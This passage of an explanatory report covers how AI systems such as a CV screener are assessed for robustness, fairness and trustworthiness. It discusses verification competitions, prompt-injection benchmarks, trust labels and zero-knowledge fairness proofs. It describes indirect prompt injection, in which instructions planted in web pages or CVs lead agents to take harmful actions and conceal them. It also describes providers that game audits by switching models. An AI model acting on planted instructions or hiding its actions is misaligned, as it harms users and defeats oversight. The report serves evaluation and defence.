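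Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner solved 3,164 cases and made one such error, while the tool in fourth place made 94 such errors. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor should ask for such proofs, or at least run two unrelated verifiers. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision.

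Exact verification could be practical for a conventional screener with a dozen numerical inputs. It could also prove something more useful than stability under noise, for example that an extra year of experience never lowers an applicant's score. The competition already includes properties of this kind.

### Why rewording is so hard to cover

The hospital would want a guarantee that a screener built on a language model never changes its recommendation when a CV is reworded without changing its meaning, but no such guarantee exists. With photographs, a small change in pixel values is a reasonable stand-in for a change that people would ignore, but text has no comparable measure. Counting changed words would not work, because adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word.

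Checking every possible text is also infeasible. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore argues that verification is feasible only for sets of texts that a compact rule can describe. It also argues against limiting how sharply a language model's output can change with its input, because a single word sometimes needs to change the output a lot.

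Existing certificates for text replace "same meaning" with something countable. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) limits the number of changed tokens, which would allow "has" to become "lacks" but would exclude most paraphrases. *CluCERT* (2025) uses synonym substitution, which is closer to what the hospital wants. If 30 words in a CV each have four synonyms, there are about 10²¹ possible versions, but none of them moves a sentence or turns a list into a paragraph. The guarantee in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers a finite list of edits that the user declares in advance, so somebody still has to decide which edits belong on it. Methods based on random word changes are also difficult to apply to large models, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025).

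Researchers can also verify text classifiers using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. One benchmark in the verification competition uses questions in which users ask, for example, whether they are talking to a robot. Researchers generated rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contains their embeddings. The task is to prove that a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

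*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same under tiny changes to the embeddings. At one setting, the method first certified 54% of 50 samples, but some of its certificates were wrong. The researchers then increased the safety margin until no errors appeared in 450 checks, which reduced the certified share to 40%. Because they chose the margin this way, the guarantee depends partly on testing instead of proof.

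Text output adds another problem, because changing one generated token affects all the later ones, and a different opening word may be acceptable (*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, 2026). The problem arises for a screener that writes an assessment of each applicant, but not for one that answers only "shortlist" or "reject".

### What developers report for language models and agents

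When evaluators have no proven bound, they report how often a set of attacks succeeds. Many recent benchmarks for agents test indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a CV. Singapore's Starter Kits also recommend testing for this.

| Benchmark | What it covered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, reported in March 2026 | 464 participants, more than 271,000 attempts, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
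| INFUSE, October 2026 | 40 tasks, more than 21,000 attack runs | 19.6% on average by a language-model judge, 15.4% by fixed rules |

The competition figures come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attack counted as successful only if the agent both took a harmful action and concealed it. Every model failed at least sometimes. The rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, but a low rate per attempt should not reassure a company that receives thousands of CVs.

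*INFUSE* (2026) also measured whether agents still completed their tasks. Attack success rates need to be read alongside a measure of useful work, because an agent that refused every task would score 0%. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fairly low success rate of 8.4%, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview succeeded 41.9% of the time. Both are small, inexpensive models, so these figures don't indicate how the strongest agents would perform.

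The two benchmarks use different tasks, attackers and definitions of success, so the higher average in INFUSE does not mean that agents became less secure between March and October. The choice of judge alone changes the INFUSE average by more than 4 points.

Attack collections also become outdated. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on many others, with transfer rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks that worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on stronger ones. A vendor could therefore get an excellent result by testing a new model with attacks collected from weak ones. Buyers should ask when the attacks were collected, against which models, and whether anyone tried new attacks on the finished product. The last question matters because *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* found that robustness rankings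 can change when the same model runs inside a different agent.

### Standards and what auditors lack

ISO and IEC have a series called *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, explains how to choose and use formal methods, which include exact verification. Both help assessors plan their work, but neither sets a universal pass mark. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

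To establish what a robustness audit should contain, Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and every requirement had at least 72% support. Such high agreement is not very informative, because respondents could approve every requirement without giving anything up. The written comments are more useful. Respondents wanted practical guidance that does not depend on a particular tool, and clearer thresholds and evidence requirements. One named "unclear access scope" as a barrier, meaning that auditors do not know in advance what they may inspect. Others feared that a uniform procedure would overburden low-risk systems.

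Only 42 of the 128 survey respondents had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. The survey therefore mainly reflects the views of people who build and test AI systems. No one has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

Two respondents noticed a requirement missing from the original list, and it became the 44th. Under this requirement, auditors should identify the outside models, data and services that a system depends on, and state how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. This would apply to a screener built on a licensed language model, because the vendor may be unable to inspect that model or learn when its supplier changes it. A robustness result from March may no longer describe the product that the hospital uses in June.

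## How labels and questionnaires turn answers into a public mark

Few customers would read the accuracy tables and confidence intervals that a good assessor produces. A label condenses these results, or a company's answers to a questionnaire, into something a customer can understand in seconds. An information card describes a system without rating it, a graded label gives it a score, and a seal shows only that it passed.

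These formats draw heavily on the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It describes the model's intended use, the data used to test it and how well it performed for different groups. A card for the CV screener would show its error rates for men and women side by side. Such figures are useful to engineers but not to most job applicants.

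### Information cards

In July 2026 Singapore introduced a "chatbot info card" for ordinary users. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* encourages every organisation that offers a chatbot to the public to publish one. The card answers four questions that IMDA drew from interviews with local users: what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. Each answer should contain at least one "substantive disclosure", a concrete statement that users can act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify important answers meets this standard, but "We take safety seriously" does not.

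Suppose the screening vendor adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. Its card could meet the minimum in four sentences: "The chatbot answers questions about vacancies but gives no legal advice. It sometimes gets closing dates wrong, so applicants should check the advertisement. It stores conversations for 90 days. Applicants can report errors by email." These facts are useful and much easier to find on a card than in a privacy policy. But an applicant would not learn how often the dates are wrong, and could not compare this chatbot with one whose card covers a different risk.

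IMDA leaves nearly everything beyond the minimum to the deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot. It suggests that deployers explain how they know their safeguards work, but accepts a description of the testing instead of scores. A deployer that builds on another company's model has to disclose only what it can reasonably find out about that model. The suggested risks include harmful content, dangers to children, emotional dependence and inaccurate professional advice, but not unequal treatment of different groups, so a deployer could follow the guidelines in full without mentioning fairness.

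The scheme is voluntary, and no outside body checks the cards. A card has no expiry date, though IMDA wants deployers to update it when the chatbot's abilities or safety change noticeably, and suggests a review about once a year. The scheme doesn't cover tools that only a company's own staff use, so the hospital's recruiters would not get a card for the screener itself.

The card's main strength is that critics can check its claims. If a journalist found that the vendor kept conversations for a year, the 90-day statement would be plainly false. IMDA hopes that the public will hold deployers to their commitments in this way, which works only if the commitments are specific. According to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’*, organisations including Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the following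 six to 12 months, which is a weaker commitment than promising to publish a card.

### Graded labels

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the German AI Ethics Impact Group, proposed a label that would go further and grade AI systems. The idea came from the EU's energy label for household appliances. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also writes standards and tests products, took up the proposal. Its project head, Sebastian Hallensleben, told VDE (2022) that the label would grade each system from A to G in categories such as transparency, fairness and robustness.

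The method is called VCIO, after the four levels it works through: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set it out as a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with companies such as Bosch, SAP and Siemens. The specification has five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. To grade the CV screener's fairness, an assessor would work downwards:

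- **Value:** fairness.
- **Criterion:** the developer assured fairness during development.
- **Indicator:** the developer has metrics in place to track fairness.
- **Observable:** what the assessor finds, which determines the rating.

For this indicator, a developer with no metric gets a G, one with a single metric gets an E and one with several gets a D. A C requires several metrics that fully match the developer's own definition of fairness throughout the system's life. For a B, the developer must also have worked out the metrics with the people affected, and for an A, it must also document them publicly.

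None of these ratings depends on the metrics' results. A screener with an impact ratio of 0.5 could get an A if its developer measured the problem thoroughly and in public. The other six indicators under this criterion do not require a particular result either. They cover, for example, whether the developer identified marginalised groups and checked the data for bias. As with AI Verify, the lack of a threshold is defensible, and a careful developer is more likely to find and fix a problem. But a hospital manager who sees "Fairness: A" will probably think it rates the software, when it is closer to a grade for the vendor's working methods.

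In the 2022 specification, the fairness grade also covers environmental sustainability and working conditions in the supply chain, which few buyers would expect. Environmental sustainability was one of six separate values in the 2020 proposal, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The most precise measurement under fairness is the share of renewable energy in the developer's data centres, which must reach 99% for a B.

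For reliability, the assessor checks whether the developer has described the system's operating conditions, tested the system under them and designed it to cope when they change. An A for coping with change requires the system to monitor its surroundings and adapt, but the specification sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not require an outside assessor or give the ratings an expiry date. They also let the supplier of a component, such as a language model, establish that component's ratings, and the maker of the final product can then use them without a further check. They set no minimum grade for any use, so the hospital would have to decide whether a C is good enough for hiring.

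### Averaging or taking the minimum

The final grade depends heavily on how the assessor combines the ratings. VDE SPEC 90012 converts A to 0, B to 1 and so on up to 6 for G, then takes the average and rounds it to a whole number. Suppose the screener gets these ratings for fairness during development:

| Indicator | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Considered everyone the system affects | A | 0 |
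| Defined the target groups | A | 0 |
| Identified marginalised groups and the risks to them | B | 1 |
| Committed to a definition of fairness | B | 1 |
| Has metrics to track fairness | G | 6 |
| Analysed the data for harmful bias | B | 1 |
| Justified trade-offs with other aims | B | 1 |

The scores add up to 10, and 10/7 ≈ 1.4, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B. If the assessor used the worst rating instead, the criterion would get a G. The vendor has written a good deal about fairness but has no way to tell whether its product is fair, and the averaged grade doesn't show this.

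The specification then averages the three criteria with equal weight. With an A for working conditions and a B for the environment, the screener scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.7, which is a B for fairness overall. In an extreme case, a vendor that had done no work on discrimination would get a G for fairness during development but an A for the other two criteria. It would score (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is a C for fairness overall.

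Always taking the minimum would be unreasonable too. A vendor with an A on every other indicator would get a G for fairness if it didn't know in detail how its electronic waste is processed. Averaging makes sense where strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Using renewable energy cannot make up for a missing fairness test, so the minimum makes sense for indispensable items like that test.

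The specification can mark an indispensable item as a negative anchor indicator, which means that a G on that item gives the whole criterion a G, whatever its other ratings. However, the fairness tables mark no indicator as an anchor, and the final step, which combines the criteria, has no anchors. Hauschke and Hildebrandt do use the lowest rating where a system has several parts, so if a vendor documents one dataset well and another badly, the worse rating counts. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same rule to auditors of AI agents. They grade an audit on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor shares components such as a language model with the system it checks, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

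A label should therefore show the ratings behind the grade, or at least the worst one. A buyer could then see the missing metric and decide how much it matters.

In July 2026 VDE still offered the specification, but VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* does not name any product with the label. The method continues to be used in MISSION KI, a German initiative for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. When the government announced the initiative, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) described its aim as a seal of quality. The result, which the partners presented in November 2025, was a voluntary standard with an online testing portal. According to the OECD catalogue's entry, a company describes its system, rates it against a VCIO catalogue, documents its evidence and produces a report.

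MISSION KI has one clear advantage over the original label, which is that its emphasis depends on how the AI is used. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) explains that companies first analyse what needs protection, and this determines which requirements receive most attention. Non-discrimination would matter more for a CV screener than for software that schedules machine maintenance. But the company does this analysis itself, so it also influences which of its system's weaknesses count.

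### Seals

A service either receives a seal or does not. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative foundation launched in January 2022, covers all kinds of digital services, including those that make automated decisions. According to *Digital Trust Label Certification*, published by the testing company SGS, a service must meet all 35 criteria, which span security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. SGS audits the service for a fixed price, a panel of experts reviews the findings, and the label lasts three years.

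Requiring a service to meet every criterion is equivalent to judging it by its lowest score, so a good privacy policy cannot make up for poor security. It also means that small error rates add up. If an auditor had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a compliant service on each of the 35 criteria, and the errors were independent, the service would have about a 30% chance of failing at least one. This gives the owner of a seal a reason to choose criteria that an auditor can settle from documents, and to avoid difficult questions such as whether an explanation is faithful.

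A vendor might replace the model behind its screener several times before the three-year label expires. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) does adapt the label to AI by adding criteria written with generative AI in mind, many of which also apply to other systems.

Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* describes a scheme run by the foundation, in which a committee of independent experts reviewed each audit report. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) reports that the foundation handed the whole scheme to SGS in January 2025. SGS had been the label's auditor from early on. It now both runs the label and sells the audit, so it has more to gain from awarding labels than the foundation did, though the expert panel remains as a safeguard.

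Denmark's D-seal, launched in 2021, certifies a whole company for its IT security and responsible use of data. A buyer can learn from the seal that a vendor is generally careful, but not whether a particular model treats applicants fairly.

IEEE, the international engineering association, runs a scheme for AI called CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy but not robustness. The applicant writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how the product meets the criteria. According to IEEE, an authorised certifier then reviews this and the supporting material, and decides whether to grant the mark and an entry in a public registry. Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) describes the first certificate from the testing company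 TÜV SÜD, issued to an Austrian logistics start-up.

IEEE also licenses individual assessors to award a second logo, "Assessed with CertifAIEd AI Ethics", for which the assessed company pays a yearly fee. A company can later upgrade to full certification. The two logos share a name, so a customer would need to know the scheme well to realise that only the full certification logo means a certifier has reviewed the product.

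| Scheme | Who supplies the answers | Who checks them | How long the result lasts | Known holders | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot info card | The deployer | Nobody outside | Until the chatbot changes; yearly review suggested | Google, Meta and others plan to use the guidelines | New in July |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Whoever does the rating | No outside check required | No fixed term | VDE names none | Still on offer |
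| MISSION KI | The provider | The provider | The provider keeps monitoring | Produces a report, not a seal | Portal open |
| Digital Trust Label | The service's owner | SGS, then an expert panel | Three years | Five companies by May 2022 | On offer from SGS |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | The applicant | An authorised certifier | Yearly fee for the "assessed" logo | Vienna and Digicust, among others | Open to applicants |

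Few products seem to carry any of these marks. Zahn (2022), in *WEF 2022*, gives the Swiss figure and adds that 14 more companies had committed to getting the label that year. Yet the Swiss foundation cites a study that found more than 50 similar initiatives worldwide. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), an EU-funded review, shortlisted 11 schemes, each of which had to be already developed and in use. But one of the 11 was a German commission's recommendation for a compulsory label, and another was a British fairness certificate whose criteria industry had yet to define.

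Testing companies keep adding marks. TÜV SÜD has introduced one for AI not covered by the EU's strict rules, and its first uses include software that controls automatic sliding doors to save energy. Such products are easy to certify, and few people worry about whether to trust them.

### The questionnaires behind the marks

Many marks begin as a questionnaire. It becomes a mark when somebody adds a rule for scoring the answers and publishes the result.

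The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) does not produce a public mark. The European Commission's expert group on AI published it in 2020 for organisations to assess themselves against its seven requirements. Verma and colleagues list these as human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A team developing the CV screener would answer, for instance, whether it has a procedure to avoid creating unfair bias. A truthful "yes" shows only that the procedure exists. ALTAI is useful for prompting discussion, since a question about disabled applicants may make the team realise that nobody has tested the software on those applicants' CVs. Outsiders don't see that discussion, so ALTAI gives them much weaker evidence.

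*capAI* (2022), a procedure from the University of Oxford, was designed to turn an organisation's internal answers about its AI system into a public record. The organisation uses an internal protocol to review the system at five stages, from design to retirement. It then prepares a summary for the EU's database of high-risk systems and, if it wishes, a scorecard for customers. The stated aim is an "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable assessment". The scorecard could help with comparisons, but a self-review isn't independent in the sense certifiers use. The procedure also follows the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so a company would need to check it against the final law.

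The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, from September 2026, helps public bodies identify and treat risks in their AI projects. Project teams can respond to a risk by having people "independent from the AI project team" test the system, and by keeping logs that make it auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit does not specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. A colleague from another team and an outside laboratory would both qualify, though their findings deserve different weight. If a department turned its answers into a public mark, readers could not tell which had done the testing.

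### How people respond to labels

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments on whether a label makes people trust an AI system. Participants in the first two imagined applying for a job at a company that used MyJob, a fictional system, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a note explaining it, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated MyJob on seven-point scales.

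The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label. The detailed label added the expert group's seven requirements to the simple design.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, from social media and direct messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
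| 2 | Same experiment | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, similar to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The third experiment gives the best evidence about the general public, and its effects are much smaller than those in the second. The label raised average willingness to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04, or from mild reluctance to neutrality. Participants were responding to imaginary products, and people may behave differently when a real job is at stake.

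The third experiment also compared high-stakes systems, which assessed job applications, with low-stakes ones, which recommended music. De Almeida and colleagues expected the label to matter more for the high-stakes systems, partly because Scharowski and colleagues had earlier found that people preferred labels in such settings. But the label's effect was about the same for both. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use a label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already considered the risks. If so, a label with weak criteria could do most harm in hiring or medicine, where people rely on it as readily as they do when the stakes are low.

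Participants in the third experiment also rated a second system that had no label. Those who saw a label on the other system rated the unlabelled one lower for competence than the other participants did (3.92 against 4.21) and were less willing to use it (3.03 against 3.32). A good product could therefore lose customers because a competitor bought a label. This result needs caution because participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", which no company would advertise. The order was also random, so half of them seem to have rated the unlabelled system before seeing the other one, when a label could not yet have influenced their rating.

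The three experiments do not show whether readers distinguish a self-declared mark from a checked one, because no group saw a mark that the company had awarded itself. Participants who received details of how the label was awarded read that a specialist foundation had used a panel of experts. Some results suggest that many readers would miss the difference. In the second experiment, listing the seven requirements raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point over the simple label, although the list contained no information about how well MyJob performed.

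Researchers could easily test this directly by showing one group the label with the words "checked by an independent body" and another group the same label with "declared by the manufacturer". If willingness to use the system varied as much as in the third experiment, they would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Until someone runs this test, label designers should assume that a small line of text about who did the checking will have little effect.

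### Voluntary labels under the EU AI Act

In 2020 the European Commission suggested a voluntary label for lower-risk AI, but the AI Act does not include one and encourages voluntary codes of conduct instead. The idea still had support while the Act was being negotiated. According to Adra-e, 14 member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, called for more self-certification to encourage developers to make their systems trustworthy.

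The argument for labels is strongest for products that the Act barely regulates. VDE points out that limited-risk systems face only transparency requirements, so a developer who does more than the law demands has no standard way to prove it. Common criteria would also help public bodies compare bids. Small companies might gain most, since they lack the reputation and legal departments of large ones. *Self-Regulation under the EU AI Act* concludes from an analysis of existing labels and certificates that they can bring small and medium-sized firms more customer trust, easier market entry and lower legal risk. These benefits are plausible, but the analysis did not measure how companies fared after joining a scheme.

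The main objection is that a mark can raise trust without raising quality. People trusted MyJob more when it had a label, even though MyJob did not exist and the label could not have reflected how well it worked. A company that can gain trust by filling in a questionnaire has little commercial reason to pay for better software.

A mark should raise trust only to the extent that bad products are less likely than good ones to get it. Suppose half of all CV screeners are good. If a well-checked seal goes to 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, a screener with the seal has an 82% chance of being good. If vendors can award themselves the mark, and 90% of good screeners and 80% of bad ones end up with it, that chance is only 53%. The hospital should therefore trust the first mark much more than the second, even if they look alike.

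A label can also improve quality directly, by giving a vendor a list of faults to fix before applying. This works only if a bad product would fail the criteria. Under VDE SPEC 90012, a vendor can improve its fairness grade by switching its data centres to renewable energy. Requiring an impact ratio above 0.8, on a large enough sample of data chosen by an outsider, would be harder to satisfy without changing the software.

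## What an outside checker needs to see, and proofs that keep the model secret

An outside assessor can check only what its access allows. The screening vendor's brochure is enough to confirm that the vendor has a fairness policy, but the assessor would need the vendor's records to count how many women real employers turned away. Vendors resist giving deeper access because the model is their main asset and the records contain applicants' personal details. Cryptographers have therefore developed ways to prove facts about a model without revealing it, though so far these work best on models far smaller than those behind chatbots.

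### What each level of access allows

| Access | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the vendor names a metric, groups and a threshold | Whether the vendor names an explanation method | Whether the vendor states conditions and limits |
| Black-box queries | Selection rates on the assessor's own CVs; the effect of changing a name | Whether correcting the stated reason changes the decision | Failure rates under scanning errors or known attacks |
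| Output scores | Selection rates at any cut-off | How far each input moves the score | How close a decision is to flipping |
| Weights | The same tests, run in private | What the model computes internally, in part | Exact verification; stronger attack tests |
| Training data and internal records | Selection rates for real applicants; bias in the labels | What reasons applicants actually received | Past failures; kinds of CV missing from training |

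An assessor cannot verify fairness, explainability or robustness from documents alone, but can use them to decide what to test. Black-box access is enough for most of the tests in the earlier sections. It is also enough for randomised smoothing, which provides one kind of mathematical guarantee using only a classifier's answers to noisy inputs. However, an assessor with only black-box access cannot compute true positive rates without CVs that experts have judged, and usually cannot find out why a disparity arises. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) adds that a company can excuse any bias that a black-box audit finds as an overlooked bug.

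Scores reveal differences that pass-or-fail decisions hide. Suppose half of the men and half of the women pass at a cut-off of 70, but the men who pass score about 85 and the women about 72. The decisions look fair, yet an employer that raised the cut-off to 75 would reject nearly every woman.

An assessor who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the vendor cannot see the test. Exact verification also requires the weights. But only records show who applies and what happens to them. Records alone are not always enough, since those in the Barcelona audit showed disparities but not their cause.

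Companies can give auditors deep access and still keep their information confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest, for example, that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement.

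### Making sure the test describes the product

A company that knows what a test will contain can prepare its system to do well on it. The simplest safeguard is for the assessor to choose the test data and keep it secret. Sending the test CVs a few at a time among ordinary requests also helps, because a provider can manipulate its answers more easily if it sees every question before answering any, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). The paper also proposes that assessors work out in advance which answers would be plausible for the task. If a job legally requires a driving licence and the software shortlists people without one, the assessor should question whether the answers are genuine.

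An assessor can then come back unannounced with new CVs, so the vendor has much less to gain from preparing for one date.

The assessor can test the product more directly by drawing real decisions at random from an employer's records and checking whether the audited version decides the same CVs the same way. A few hundred rechecks will probably reveal a switch to software that decides 1% of cases differently. If the screener uses a language model, the assessor first has to allow for answers that vary between identical runs.

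Finally, the assessor can record a fingerprint of the model. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight produces a different string. If the deployed model has the same fingerprint as the audited one, the two files are identical. But somebody has to compute the fingerprint on the vendor's servers, and an assessor who accepts the string the vendor reports has gained very little. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can each remove the need to trust the vendor's report.

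### How many queries a fairness audit needs

If the model stays the same, the sample-size formula for selection rates gives the number of answers an auditor needs from it. It is harder to determine what those answers still prove if the vendor replaces the model after the audit.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a guarantee called manipulation-proofness to deal with this. The auditor considers every model the vendor might be using that agrees with all the answers so far. The audit is manipulation-proof if the fairness gap is nearly the same for all of them, because the vendor then can't change the gap much by switching between them.

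For flexible models the guarantee is almost impossible to obtain. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models that can produce any pattern of decisions at all. The gap in selection rates can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, and the span that remains possible after an audit is:

Span = 2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

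Suppose the population is 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The auditor queries 100 of each, and the software advances 50 of each. A replacement model could repeat those 200 answers, advance all 900 other men and reject all 900 other women. The rates would then be 95% and 5%, a gap of 0.9 in favour of men. Another replacement could produce the same gap in favour of women, so the possible gaps span 1.8. To reduce that span to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

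The formula contains only the number of people queried in each group, not which people they were. No strategy for picking informative CVs can therefore beat random sampling against such a model. Simpler models leave the vendor less freedom. If the auditor knows that the screener adds up points for five qualifications, a few hundred answers may pin down most of the rule. For random sampling, the number of queries needed grows roughly as:

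log(number of possible models) / (permitted change in the gap)²

Halving the permitted change quadruples the number of queries needed, while doubling the number of possible models adds only a fixed number. Choosing queries carefully can sometimes reduce the total, but Godinot and colleagues note that the minimum is hard even to approximate, and that the one practical method requires training many copies of the model.

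Godinot and colleagues also measured the effect with four common kinds of model, querying 10% of each of three datasets. On census records of 22,268 people, the gap could change only a little with simple linear models, but it could vary across a span of nearly 2 with the most flexible models. The effect was weaker on the COMPAS data. They argue from these results that regulators should have more than black-box access.

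The theorem describes a worst case. A vendor that advanced every remaining man could not sell its product, and the theorem assumes that the auditor can catch a switch only by repeating old questions. An auditor who can return with new questions is in a much better position, so the result is mainly an argument against one-off audits. Queries still cannot establish that applicants get the same model as the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how far this exposes the standard black-box fairness audit to a dishonest provider.

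If the provider is honest, an auditor can still save money by choosing queries well. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The auditor keeps a set of smaller stand-in models that reproduce the scores seen so far, and each new query narrows the range of fairness values across these models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) addresses a vendor's fear that an auditor could reconstruct its model from the answers. Each query contains one person from every protected group, and the auditor learns how the model treats them relative to one another but not its prediction for any individual.

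### Proving fairness without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof offers something close to the evidence that comes from full access while the weights stay secret. The procedure has four steps:

1. The vendor commits to the model by publishing a short string computed from its weights. The string reveals nothing about them, but the vendor cannot later find different weights that match it.
2. On its own computers, the vendor calculates the property it wants to claim.
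3. The vendor generates a proof that the committed model has this property.
4. Anyone with the string, the claim and the proof can run a program that accepts or rejects it.

An honest vendor can always produce a proof that passes, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of doing so for a false claim, and the person checking learns nothing else about the weights. These proofs take a lot of computation because each multiplication in a neural network becomes a small algebraic statement to prove, and a large network performs billions of them. Designers reduce the computation by relying on the fact that an answer is often easier to check than to find.

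*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate with their decision. The certificate covers a form of individual fairness by stating a distance. People of any sex or race get the same decision as the applicant if their other characteristics lie within that distance of the applicant's.

Suppose a simple screener accepts men with at least four years of experience and women with at least five. A woman with eight years is three years above the women's limit and four above the men's. Her certificate is the smaller of these, three years. A woman with four and a half years gets no certificate, because the screener rejects her but would accept a man with the same CV. FairProof puts all the unprotected inputs on a common scale and combines them into a single distance.

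FairProof finds the distance by searching. The neural networks it handles divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The search starts in the applicant's region and moves outwards across the nearest boundaries until it reaches a point where the decision changes. FairProof repeats the search for each sex and keeps the shortest distance.

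The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units in the network, so the proof covers only those the search visited. The vendor proves that the search began in the right region, moved only between neighbouring regions, measured each distance correctly, always chose the nearest boundary and correctly identified where the decision changes. To save computation, FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface containing a boundary instead of to the boundary itself, so the certificate can understate fairness but never overstate it.

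The test networks were tiny, each with two hidden layers, and the largest had eight units in one layer and two in the other. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate and seconds to check, and it occupied 43.5 kilobytes. Franzese and colleagues put the time for a network with 130 parameters at about four minutes per decision. Yadav and colleagues assumed the commitment step, for which standard methods exist, and did not implement it.

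FairProof's metric can also miss disparities between groups. If the software marks applicants down for career breaks, a woman with a long break may receive a large certificate for her rejection, because men with the same break are rejected too. A group metric such as the impact ratio would reveal the disparity if more women than men have breaks.

### Linking a proof to live decisions

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to prove group fairness for decisions people have actually received. The vendor commits to a model and proves that it meets a group fairness metric on the vendor's own data. Later, each person who gets a decision sends the auditor a fingerprint of their input and the decision. The fingerprint hides both, and the exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

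At audit time, the vendor proves that its recorded decisions meet the metric. The auditor then picks decisions at random from each group, and for each one the vendor proves that the committed model produced it and that it matches the person's fingerprint. Suppose the reported fairness gap differs from the true one by ε, and the auditor checks ν decisions per group. The chance that the vendor escapes detection is at most:

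(1 − ε/2)^ν

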